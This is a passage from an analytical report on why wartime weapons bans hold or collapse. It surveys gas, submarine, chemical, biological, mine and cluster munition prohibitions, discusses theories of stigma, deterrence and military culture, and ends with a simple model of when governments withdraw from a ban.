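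The cluster munition figures follow current use more closely. The 1,063 casualties recorded for 2025 are the second-highest yearly total in the survey's history, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Ukraine accounted for 927 of them, including 902 from attacks. Myanmar, the only other country with recorded attack casualties, had 44. Adding the two surveys' totals would probably count some people hurt by old submunitions twice.

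### How to tell whether outsiders still feel the stigma

A government that felt no stigma would openly use these weapons whenever they were useful. Possible signs of stigma therefore include denying their use, hiding dealings in them, making excuses, holding back when they would help, and struggling to find companies and allies willing to take part. Each of these can have other causes, so it is useful evidence only where stigma explains it better.

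Few of the states that never joined issued outright denials. Turkish official sources did deny that two state-owned companies had any part in the Ukraine deal, although the American notice lists both. The denial probably had more to do with Russia, which had demanded that the transfer stop, than with cluster munitions. Turkey had reasons to avoid appearing to arm Ukraine openly.

Some states that never joined the ban treated cluster munitions as shameful when an enemy used them. Israel and Cambodia both protested about alleged use against them, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) took this as proof that the stigma affects outsiders. The protests show that both governments expected an audience to care, but not that either would give up the weapon. About two weeks after the survey reported Israel's protest, an Israeli company agreed to make new cluster shells for the United States.

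Secrecy is easier to find than restraint. Biden hid the quantities he sent, the Tomer contract stayed out of the news for months, and Hegseth's memo became known only when The Washington Post obtained it. According to Turkish press reports that Nazli cites, the Turkish deal became public by mistake, because exporters did not split the shipment into batches small enough to avoid notifying Congress, as they usually do with sensitive shipments.

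But armies keep many things secret, including how much ammunition an ally has. Biden's officials announced the transfers and withheld only the numbers, which would have been useful to Russia. The months of silence over the Tomer contract fit the stigma explanation better, since admitting that the Pentagon was buying artillery shells carried less military risk, but nobody has shown that officials deliberately kept the contract quiet.

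The excuses are the best evidence that American officials still take the stigma seriously. Both Trump administrations defended only mines that switch themselves off, and the 2025 memo repeatedly promises to limit harm to "non-combatants". The notice on the Turkish deal pointed out that Ukraine already had similar munitions, implying that one more delivery would add little. Officials would not need these arguments if nobody objected to the weapons. But excuses can also weaken a ban by suggesting that there is an acceptable way to use the weapon.

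A state's use of a weapon is better evidence of restraint than its statements. American restraint looks impressive by this measure. Apart from one strike in Yemen in 2009, American forces had not used cluster munitions in combat since 2003, according to Jacobs and Houlahan, and they used no anti-personnel mines even when the 2020 policy allowed it. But for most of that time they fought insurgents, with control of the air and plenty of precision weapons. Russia and Ukraine have been in the opposite position, and both have used the weapons heavily. No treaty barred Ukraine from using cluster munitions, so its case shows what a state outside the ban does when it needs the weapon.

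Companies have probably restrained the United States more than its own officials have. No American company makes cluster munitions today, so the Pentagon had to order them from Israel. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but the country resumed production to fill the American contract, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Stigma may explain why American companies left the business, but a lack of orders could also explain it. Either way, the shortage of suppliers somewhat delayed the Pentagon and raised its costs, but did not stop it from ordering the weapons.

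Allies outside the treaties have cooperated, and six companies, one of them in a member state, were willing to take part in the Turkish deal. The campaigners' survey also found evidence that the United States plans to resume making cluster munitions at home. If an American manufacturer accepts the work, the Pentagon will no longer have to look abroad for suppliers.

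## What happened to earlier weapons bans in wartime?

Ukraine is the only member of either treaty that has faced a full-scale invasion, so older bans offer a longer record. Germany broke the first ban on gas within nine months of the start of the First World War. Germany and the United States both dropped the rules on submarine attacks in the Second World War. The European powers almost entirely kept a later gas ban when they fought one another in that war, although Italy had already broken it in Ethiopia. Syria and the Soviet Union secretly violated treaties while remaining members. None of the governments that broke these rules gave notice and withdrew first.

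These cases can help explain why governments behaved as they did, but they cannot show how often bans fail in general. They are well known because governments broke the rules or came close, and historians pay less attention to rules that nobody wanted to break. Most of the cases also involve the same few great powers.

### Gas in the First World War

On 29 July 1899, governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The declaration applied only to wars between countries that had joined it, and it lapsed if any other country entered the war on either side (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Britain did not join until 30 August 1907, according to the letter of accession in the British government's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907).

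By the end of 1914, the armies in France and Belgium were stuck in trenches and short of shells. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, and the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. Both sides had already tested the limits of the ban on projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. French troops had fired tear gas, and Germany had used shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel so that they had a second purpose.

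On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened almost 6,000 cylinders and released roughly 160 tonnes of chlorine. The ban covered projectiles, so Germany could claim that using cylinders complied with its wording. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Britain condemned the attack, then released chlorine at Loos five months later. By 1918 the armies had used more than 100,000 tonnes of gas, which killed about 90,000 soldiers by the usual estimate.

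The narrow wording made the ban easier to evade, but a better text might have failed too. German commanders believed that gas could break the deadlock. Their enemies could eventually retaliate in kind, but had no comparable chemical industry ready to do so at once, so the threat did not deter the Germans. Gas masks then spread quickly, and gas proved to have much less military value than it had seemed to have in April 1915.

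The United States had never joined the declaration, so its entry into the war in 1917 ended the ban under the declaration's own terms. The historian Jean Pascal Zanders describes the declaration as "defunct" by 1925 on his website, The Trench.

### Gas from 1925 to 1945

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, banned the use of poisonous gases in war. It is barely a page long and came into force on 8 February 1928 (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). It did not prohibit states from making or storing gas, and it provided no inspectors or penalties. It relied heavily on shame, and its preamble describes gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925).

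Britain reserved the right under the Geneva Protocol to use gas if its enemies did so first, as the archived reference page *Primary Documents* notes. France and the Soviet Union made similar reservations. For these countries the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first, and each kept stocks in case another country broke it. The United States and Japan had not ratified it when the Second World War began.

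Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Ethiopian resistance was stronger than Italian commanders had expected, and in December Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Historians estimate that Italy used 300 to 500 tonnes in the war. Italian officials either denied using gas or justified it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion but excluded oil, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, weeks after Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to its assembly. The Italian government did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

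Japan used gas in China from 1937, in about 2,000 attacks by Chinese counts. Japan was not a party to the protocol, so its attacks did not break the treaty, though they are evidence of how outsiders behaved. Its army still tried to conceal them. Like Ethiopia, China had little gas and too few masks. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued. Japan did not stop at once, but it never made significant use of gas against American forces.

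The European powers did not use gas against one another on a significant scale in battle, although Germany and Britain both had large stocks of it. Germany had also made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. Survivors did report that in 1942 German troops pumped gas into quarries near Kerch in Crimea, where Soviet soldiers were hiding.

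Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Germany had nerve agents, and its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies did too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and dismissed the moral objections as absurd. They advised against it because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate.

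Gas was also less useful to both armies than it had been in 1915. It slowed rapid advances, most soldiers had masks, and the German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. The German government murdered millions of people in gas chambers during the same years, so moral horror cannot explain why it did not use gas on the battlefield. Scholars of norms argue that the taboo still mattered, partly because it had discouraged armies between the wars from preparing for gas warfare.

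### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War sank merchant ships without warning and helped bring the United States into the war. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships. According to the text in Hansard (1935), the record of the British parliament, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the distance to land or another ship made them safe.

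Because most of the 1930 treaty would expire at the end of 1936, eleven states restated the submarine rules in a protocol on 6 November that year. The protocol's text, in the Polish government's *Proces-Verbal*, gives the rules force "without limit of time". Germany joined on 23 November, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*. By July 1938, 37 states beyond the original eleven had accepted the rules, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, 1938).

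Germany had already gone further in talks with Britain in 1935, when its representatives promised to follow the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers". Germany abandoned that promise within about five years.

The rules removed most of what made a submarine effective. It had to surface to stop a ship, losing surprise and exposing its thin hull to gunfire. It also had no room for a merchant crew. Britain, which depended on imports, armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a German captain who followed the rules risked being sunk.

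German submarines began the war in September 1939 with orders to obey the rules. On the first day, a captain sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently mistaking it for a warship, and killed more than 110 people. Germany denied responsibility. Its naval command then loosened the restrictions step by step, and late in the year it told crews not to rescue survivors. On 17 August 1940, Germany declared that it would sink ships without warning in a wide zone around Britain.

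The United States dropped the rules much faster. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American naval officers had discussed this change for months, so the order was not simply a reaction to a Japanese breach. American submarines went on to sink more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships totalling about 4.8 million tons, over half of the merchant shipping Japan lost in the war.

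Here the weapon had proved very valuable, and neither navy had a good substitute. The American surface fleet could not operate near Japan in 1942, and the German fleet was too small to defeat the British one. Retaliation was also a weak threat. Britain's blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, and Japan used its submarines mainly against warships.

The Nuremberg tribunal found in 1946 that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink ships on sight in the waters between Denmark and Norway, and evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific. The rules remained law, but the victors' conduct made them almost impossible to enforce.

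### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects their sites. Eight members declared stocks totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified that all of these had been destroyed. The convention's verification is far stronger than that of the Ottawa Convention or the cluster munition treaty.

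Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, during its civil war. A sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people that August, and the United States had threatened air strikes. A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN removed all the weapons Syria had declared, and inspectors reported them destroyed, as the OPCW describes on its page about Syria, but the declaration was false.

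Some of Syria's explanations were hard to believe. According to Al-Bab (2020), a blog on Middle Eastern politics, Syria once claimed to have used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard gas for research, which needs only tiny amounts. It also said it had used about 2,000 chemical shells for other purposes or destroyed them.

President Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons while Syria was a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), mostly against opponents who had none. Chlorine was cheap and easy to get, and it is heavier than air, so it sinks into the tunnels and basements where people shelter from ordinary bombs. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces used both sarin and chlorine, in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.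 Syria and its ally Russia denied it throughout.

The OPCW's members responded slowly. In 2014 they set up a mission to establish whether attacks had taken place, but it could not say who was responsible. A separate body created with the UN could do so until its mandate ended in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the members gave the OPCW's own staff the power to identify perpetrators in Syria.

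In April 2020 this new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine that hit a hospital. The OPCW's executive council then gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members took away its right to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). It was the first time they had punished a member in this way (Newsday, 2026). The penalty came four years after the attacks and did not expel Syria or end its duties.

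The United States had already acted outside the treaty's institutions, firing missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 and striking again with Britain and France a year later. Neither the strikes nor the loss of votes made Assad admit what he had. The full extent of the programme began to emerge only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

The new government gave inspectors access to sites and records. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported in March that inspectors had received more than 50,000 pages of documents and that over 100 locations might have been involved. But when inspectors went to a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them the cylinders had been moved a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

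In June 2026 Syria corrected its declaration, and on 9 July the council restored its rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Nineteen of the 26 problems with the old declaration were still unresolved, so the members had to relax their original condition that Syria fix them all first. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

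### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Western intelligence agencies found that Russian troops were using it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and then shooting them in the open, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

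Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases in which Russia used tear gas or toxic munitions since 2022. *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion piece in Ammon News, repeats an earlier Ukrainian count of 10,640 cases between February 2023 and August 2025, with 2,753 soldiers seeking medical care. These figures come from one side of the war. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

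The OPCW has confirmed less, but its evidence is much better. In November 2024 it reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a front-line incident in Dnipropetrovsk region that September (OPCW, 2025). It also confirmed CS through two later visits. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the first report, calling the way the evidence was collected "highly questionable" (TASS, *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia*, 2024).

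None of these reports identified who used the grenades. The inspectors had agreed only to check whether the grenades came from the front line, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. They have the power to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and member states would have to extend it to other countries case by case. Member states have not done so for Ukraine, although the war is in its fifth year.

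Ukraine conducted its own investigation of the 2024 tear-gas incident and blamed Russian troops in a 79-page report, which the OPCW's members discussed in November 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy claimed that Ukraine's report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. On 25 November, more than thirty countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of tear gas and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators through its own procedures.

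### Why nobody has left the Chemical Weapons Convention

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw with 90 days' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Unlike the Ottawa Convention, the treaty does not delay withdrawal for a member at war, yet none of its 193 members has withdrawn.

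No government has explained publicly why it stayed while breaking the rules, but the incentives are fairly clear. Leaving would not make gas attacks lawful, because under the treaty, withdrawal does not affect duties under the Geneva Protocol. It would also amount to announcing that the country wanted chemical weapons. A member that stays can deny the accusations, ask to see the evidence and vote on what the inspectors may do. Leaving could also make certain chemicals harder to buy, because members face restrictions on selling them to countries outside the treaty.

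Russia has used its position in this way. From 2018 it led a group of states that blocked consensus decisions in the OPCW and tried to protect Syria from penalties, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher policy towards Russia. FDD suggests that Russia was less obstructive in 2022 and 2023 because it wanted to keep its council seat. But Russia remained a member after losing the seat in a November 2023 vote, so the seat cannot fully explain why it has stayed.

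Stigma therefore made open withdrawal unattractive and pushed governments towards denial, but it did not prevent use. Italy likewise used gas in Ethiopia and denied it. By contrast, the five governments that withdrew from the mine ban could openly say that they wanted the weapon.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It extended the Geneva Protocol's ban on using biological weapons to cover developing, making and storing them. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

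The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for keeping the documents of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce go as high as about 60,000 people, including those in military and agricultural institutes. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said one plant in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days.

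In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not inspect the site. Only in the 1990s did scientists confirm that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

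In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Soviet leaders. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, about twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The United States still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

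The Soviet Union was not responding to a war on its own territory, and there is no good evidence that it used these weapons in Afghanistan. Its leaders apparently did not believe that the United States had really stopped, and they had little fear of being caught. They could also already threaten whole cities with nuclear weapons.

Secrecy probably had a military advantage too. If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, the United States could have restarted its own work and developed defences. By staying, the Soviet Union kept the United States bound by a treaty that the Soviets were violating. Mines, by contrast, deter an invader only if the invader knows it may face them, which may be one reason the European states left the Ottawa Convention openly.

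### When governments broke the rules and when they kept them

The cases include eight separate decisions. "Perceived value" in the table is what the user's own leaders seem to have expected.

| Case | What happened | Perceived value | Substitute | Answer in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Western Front, 1915 | Germany broke the ban openly, through a loophole | High | Shells, but in short supply | Likely, but months away |
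| Gas, Ethiopia | Italy broke the ban and denied it | High | Ordinary bombs | Impossible |
| Gas, China | Japan, outside the protocol, used it and concealed it | Moderate to high | Ordinary weapons | Unlikely |
| Gas, Europe, 1939–45 | Both sides almost entirely kept the ban | Doubtful | Ordinary weapons | Almost certain |
| Submarines, 1939–45 | Germany and then the United States broke the rules openly | Very high | Little else could reach the ships | Possible, but cheap to bear |
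| Chemical weapons, Syria | The government broke the ban in secret and denied it | High against sheltered opponents | Ordinary bombs, less effective | Very unlikely |
| Tear gas, Ukraine | Ukraine and its allies accuse Russia, which denies it | Moderate | Drones and artillery | Possible |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | The government broke the ban in secret, in peacetime | High | Nuclear weapons | Unlikely while secret |

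Governments used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it and held back when both sides had large stocks. Italy, Japan and Syria used gas even though their conventional weapons could have achieved many of the same results. Having such alternatives may have done more to restrain governments in Europe after 1939, where gas offered little advantage and carried great risk.

The threat of an equal response did not deter Germany or the United States from unrestricted submarine warfare, because each expected to hurt the enemy far more than the enemy could hurt it by the same method. Such a threat also works only if the enemy is still holding back. Britain could promise in 1942 to start using gas if Germany did, but the Baltic states and Finland cannot deter Russia from using mines by threatening to lay their own, because Russia already lays them.

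## Why do some prohibitions hold and others give way?

Researchers usually attribute restraint in war to fear of retaliation, stigma or the habits of armed forces. Where the threat of retaliation offers no protection, as on Russia's border, a ban depends on stigma and habit. Stigma clearly influences governments, but there is little evidence that stigma alone can restrain a government that expects a major war and believes the weapon would help.

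### Clear lines between enemies

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies need a line both can recognise if they are to limit a war without negotiating. "No gas" is such a line, but "gas only in defence" is a poor one, because each side has to guess what the other will accept, and a small breach leads easily to a larger one.

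A prohibition can hold even if the line it draws is not morally sensible. A small nuclear weapon may kill fewer people than a large conventional raid, but Schelling thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons worth protecting because everyone already recognised it. Campaigners wanted total bans on mines and cluster munitions for a similar reason.

But Schelling was describing restraint between enemies who are both still holding back. The Ottawa Convention drew a clear line for its members, and Russia never joined. The clarity made breaches easy to identify, but it gave members no reason to expect Russia to hold back too.

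Fear of retaliation also cannot explain why armies sometimes did not use chemical weapons against enemies who could not reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as examples. They add that the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where they think it would have been extremely effective.

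Their list is a useful correction to famous cases such as Ethiopia and Syria, which suggest that governments always use gas on the defenceless. Some of the examples are weaker than they seem, though. Japan had gas and had used it in China, so American troops faced some risk of retaliation. In Vietnam the United States used large amounts of tear gas, partly to drive soldiers out of tunnels.

### How a weapon becomes shameful

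Political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the best-known case that stigma has restrained a powerful state. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argues that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. She compares American decisions in the war against Japan, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War.

The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 with wide public support, but in 1991 American officials effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, even though a small one might have worked well in the desert. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain the change, because neither Japan nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald think the stigma developed only after the much more powerful hydrogen bomb appeared, and then spread to nuclear weapons of every size.

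Critics of the theory reply that the United States never had its vital interests at stake in these later wars, so the taboo was never seriously tested. Price and Tannenwald accept that this may be true, but answer that American leaders in the 1950s considered using the bomb in fairly minor crises, which would now seem outrageous. That is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show what a president would do if the United States were losing a war that threatened its survival. Price and Tannenwald also acknowledge other causes of non-use, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, the opinions of allies and chance.

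Tannenwald later contrasted her view with a simpler one, in which states follow a convention against using nuclear weapons because the weapons are so destructive and defence against them is impossible. That explanation works for nuclear weapons but would be hard to extend to mines, which are small and cheap and which armies can clear.

Richard Price, also a political scientist, argues instead that stigma helped make the threat of retaliation work against gas. Fear of a reply in kind helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but commanders burned cities and sank merchant ships despite knowing that the enemy could do the same. Price explains the difference by the decades governments had spent treating gas as a special outrage, which gave any use of it great political importance and left armies badly prepared to fight with it.

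He also rejects the idea that states banned gas because it was useless. Armies have often rated it highly, and experts never settled whether it was useful.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a 1998 article on landmines, Price argued that campaigners linked mines to moral rules that people already accepted. They described mines as indiscriminate, compared them to poison gas, and put the burden on armies to prove they needed them. This explains how a weapon that most armies considered ordinary could become shameful within a few years.

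However, campaigners against landmines could not draw on the same kind of history as gas. The governments that wrote the 1925 gas ban had seen their own soldiers gassed, and many of their officers disliked the weapon. Most armies had no such dislike of mines. Gas offers one encouraging precedent, because its stigma recovered after armies used it heavily in the First World War.

### What armies are used to

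*Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, compares three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Legro found that the culture of the armed forces predicted their conduct during the war better than the strength of the rules did. German submarine officers had planned for a war on trade, while the British navy focused mainly on battleships and was slower to abandon the restrictions. The German army wanted to move quickly, and gas would have hindered that.

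Finland fits this explanation well. Its army had opposed giving up anti-personnel mines, and joining the ban did not change its view. It destroyed the last of its mines only in 2015, so many of its officers had presumably trained with them when the government decided to leave the ban ten years later.

The Baltic states fit this explanation less well if the Red Cross lawyers Droege and Brehm are right that Latvian and Estonian commanders had been sceptical of mines. Their governments left the treaty anyway, which suggests that political leaders can want a weapon for reasons their officers do not share. Military culture is also hard to measure, because a historian who knows how a navy fought can easily find signs in its past that it was always going to fight that way. Legro reduced this problem by looking at prewar plans and training, but he could not remove it.

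### What the public would accept

If people have absorbed a taboo, most of them should oppose breaking it even when doing so would help their side. Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, using a survey experiment on Americans that moved the choice the United States faced in 1945 to an imaginary war with Iran (Stanford News, 2017).

Respondents read mock news reports in which Iran had started a war and 10,000 American troops had died. In the scenario, the president could continue the ground war and capture Tehran, but another 20,000 Americans would probably die, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. He could instead bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* explains that the researchers kept the ground-war option the same for three groups and changed only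 the air strike.

| Air strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48% |

Using a nuclear weapon reduced Americans' support for a strike by about 11 percentage points when the death toll stayed the same. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced it by only about 8 more. Just over 59% said they would back the president if he ordered a nuclear strike anyway, at either death toll, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had not internalised the nuclear taboo or a strong rule against killing civilians.

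An earlier experiment by the same two researchers and Daryl Press, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), concerned a strike to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear option when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to. Most of the apparent taboo therefore seems to have been a judgment about military usefulness.

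Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery were more optimistic in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated the survey question about bombing an Iranian city with conventional weapons, but varied it to bring in law and ethics. They found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose the attack in a realistic debate. The answers also depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions. This is a serious objection to the original survey, because in a real war lawyers, allies and opposition politicians would raise the moral issues it left out.

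The scenario also made the decision easier than those presidents usually face, because the strike was meant to end the war at once. And the public does not choose targets, so a taboo among officials could hold even if voters would forgive them for breaking it.

Still, the experiments make it doubtful that voters would punish a government for using a forbidden weapon to protect their own soldiers. The votes on mines are consistent with this. Lithuania's parliament approved leaving the ban with no votes against, and no party in Ukraine's parliament opposed suspending it. But surveys of Americans about bombing Iran don't show how Finns or Lithuanians would feel about mines on their own land, which would endanger their civilians.

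### Rules made without the strongest states

Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines whether treaties can change the behaviour of powerful states that refuse to join. On mines, Bower found partial change, according to E-International Relations' review of the book. A number of states outside the Ottawa Convention had adopted some of its restrictions and said they supported an eventual complete ban. Even while rejecting the treaty, they felt obliged to respond to the expectations behind it. But Bower also found that some of them looked for other legal rules that would allow mines under narrower conditions.

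American policy since then supports the second half of Bower's argument better than the first. Hegseth's memo of December 2025 lifted the geographic limits on mines but kept the requirement that they self-destruct. Bower wrote after about twenty years in which the strongest states had little need for mines, so his evidence could not show how much of the change would survive once they needed them.

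### How bans weaken

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) separate disputes over how a rule applies from disputes over whether it is valid at all. Governments argue constantly about application because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, and these arguments can strengthen the rule by making it clearer. A rule starts to decay when governments keep questioning whether it is right, breaches spread, and others stop calling them breaches.

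Their main example of decay is the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982, and by the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped. Persuasion played a part, but so did American threats to restrict seafood imports from countries that ignored the rules and to take away their fishing rights in American waters. In 1988 the United States stopped giving foreign fleets any fishing rights there, so it could no longer threaten to remove them. Whaling countries increasingly attacked the ban itself. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

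By this test the mine ban is weaker than it was but has not collapsed. The five governments that left accepted its humanitarian aims but said that bordering Russia made the ban too dangerous to follow. They endorsed the principle while rejecting the treaty's central commitment, which was to keep it "under any circumstances". Ukraine argued about how the treaty applied, claiming that it allowed suspension. The other members rejected that claim, so they still treated suspension as a breach.

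Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, later tested the theory on more cases and again found that attacks on a rule's validity weaken it. In recent cases, governments turned to such attacks when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly, while in older cases the relative power of the challengers mattered more. Ukraine's unanswered warnings to the UN before 2022 seem like a similar grievance, although Ukraine would probably have wanted mines after the invasion whatever the UN had answered.

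Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn put more weight on punishment. In a 2012 article they argued that rules begin to disappear when states break them without penalty, which encourages others to do the same. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that a breach can even strengthen a rule if other states condemn it. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) makes a similar argument about torture, where international institutions developed the prohibition by responding to violations. This argument is a reason to take the members' criticism of Ukraine seriously, but it depends on governments eventually changing their conduct.

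Clear rules may also have a disadvantage that Schelling's argument does not capture. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine what happens when a rule's challengers are stronger than its defenders. Governments reinterpret a vague rule more narrowly when its environment is stable, but they cannot do this with a precise rule in a changing environment, so the rule disappears.

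The older UN protocol on mines survived because it restricts them only loosely, so Lithuania could reaffirm it while leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans them completely. Under a total ban, a frightened government can only comply, violate it or leave. Panke and Petersohn do not make clear how to compare the strength of a ban's defenders and opponents in a case like this. The mine ban's defenders include most of the world's states, but the strongest armies are outside it.

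*Why norms rarely die* argues that when compliance rises and falls or governments add exceptions, observers mistake these changes for the death of a rule. It disputes, for example, the claim that the rules on submarine warfare died. Those rules did remain law after 1945, as the Nuremberg judgment confirmed, but they had failed to protect merchant crews during the Second World War.

### A simple model of leaving

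A model can combine the parts of these explanations that concern a government's incentives. It adds the enemy's reply to the earlier comparison of a weapon's expected benefit with its political cost. If *p* is the chance of war, *V* the weapon's perceived military value, *R* the harm from an enemy's answer in kind and *S* the stigma cost, a government leaves a ban when

*p*(*V* − *R*) > *S*

The stigma term is outside the brackets because a government bears the stigma whether or not war comes. It gains from the weapon, and suffers the enemy's reply, only in a war. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

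| Situation | *p* | *V* | *R* | *S* | *p*(*V* − *R*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet years, enemy already uses the weapon | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 8 | 5 | Stay |
| War looks likelier | 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 | Leave |
| Quiet years, but neighbours leave together | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Leave |
| War looks likelier, but the enemy would answer in kind | 0.25 | 50 | 40 | 8 | 2.5 | Stay |

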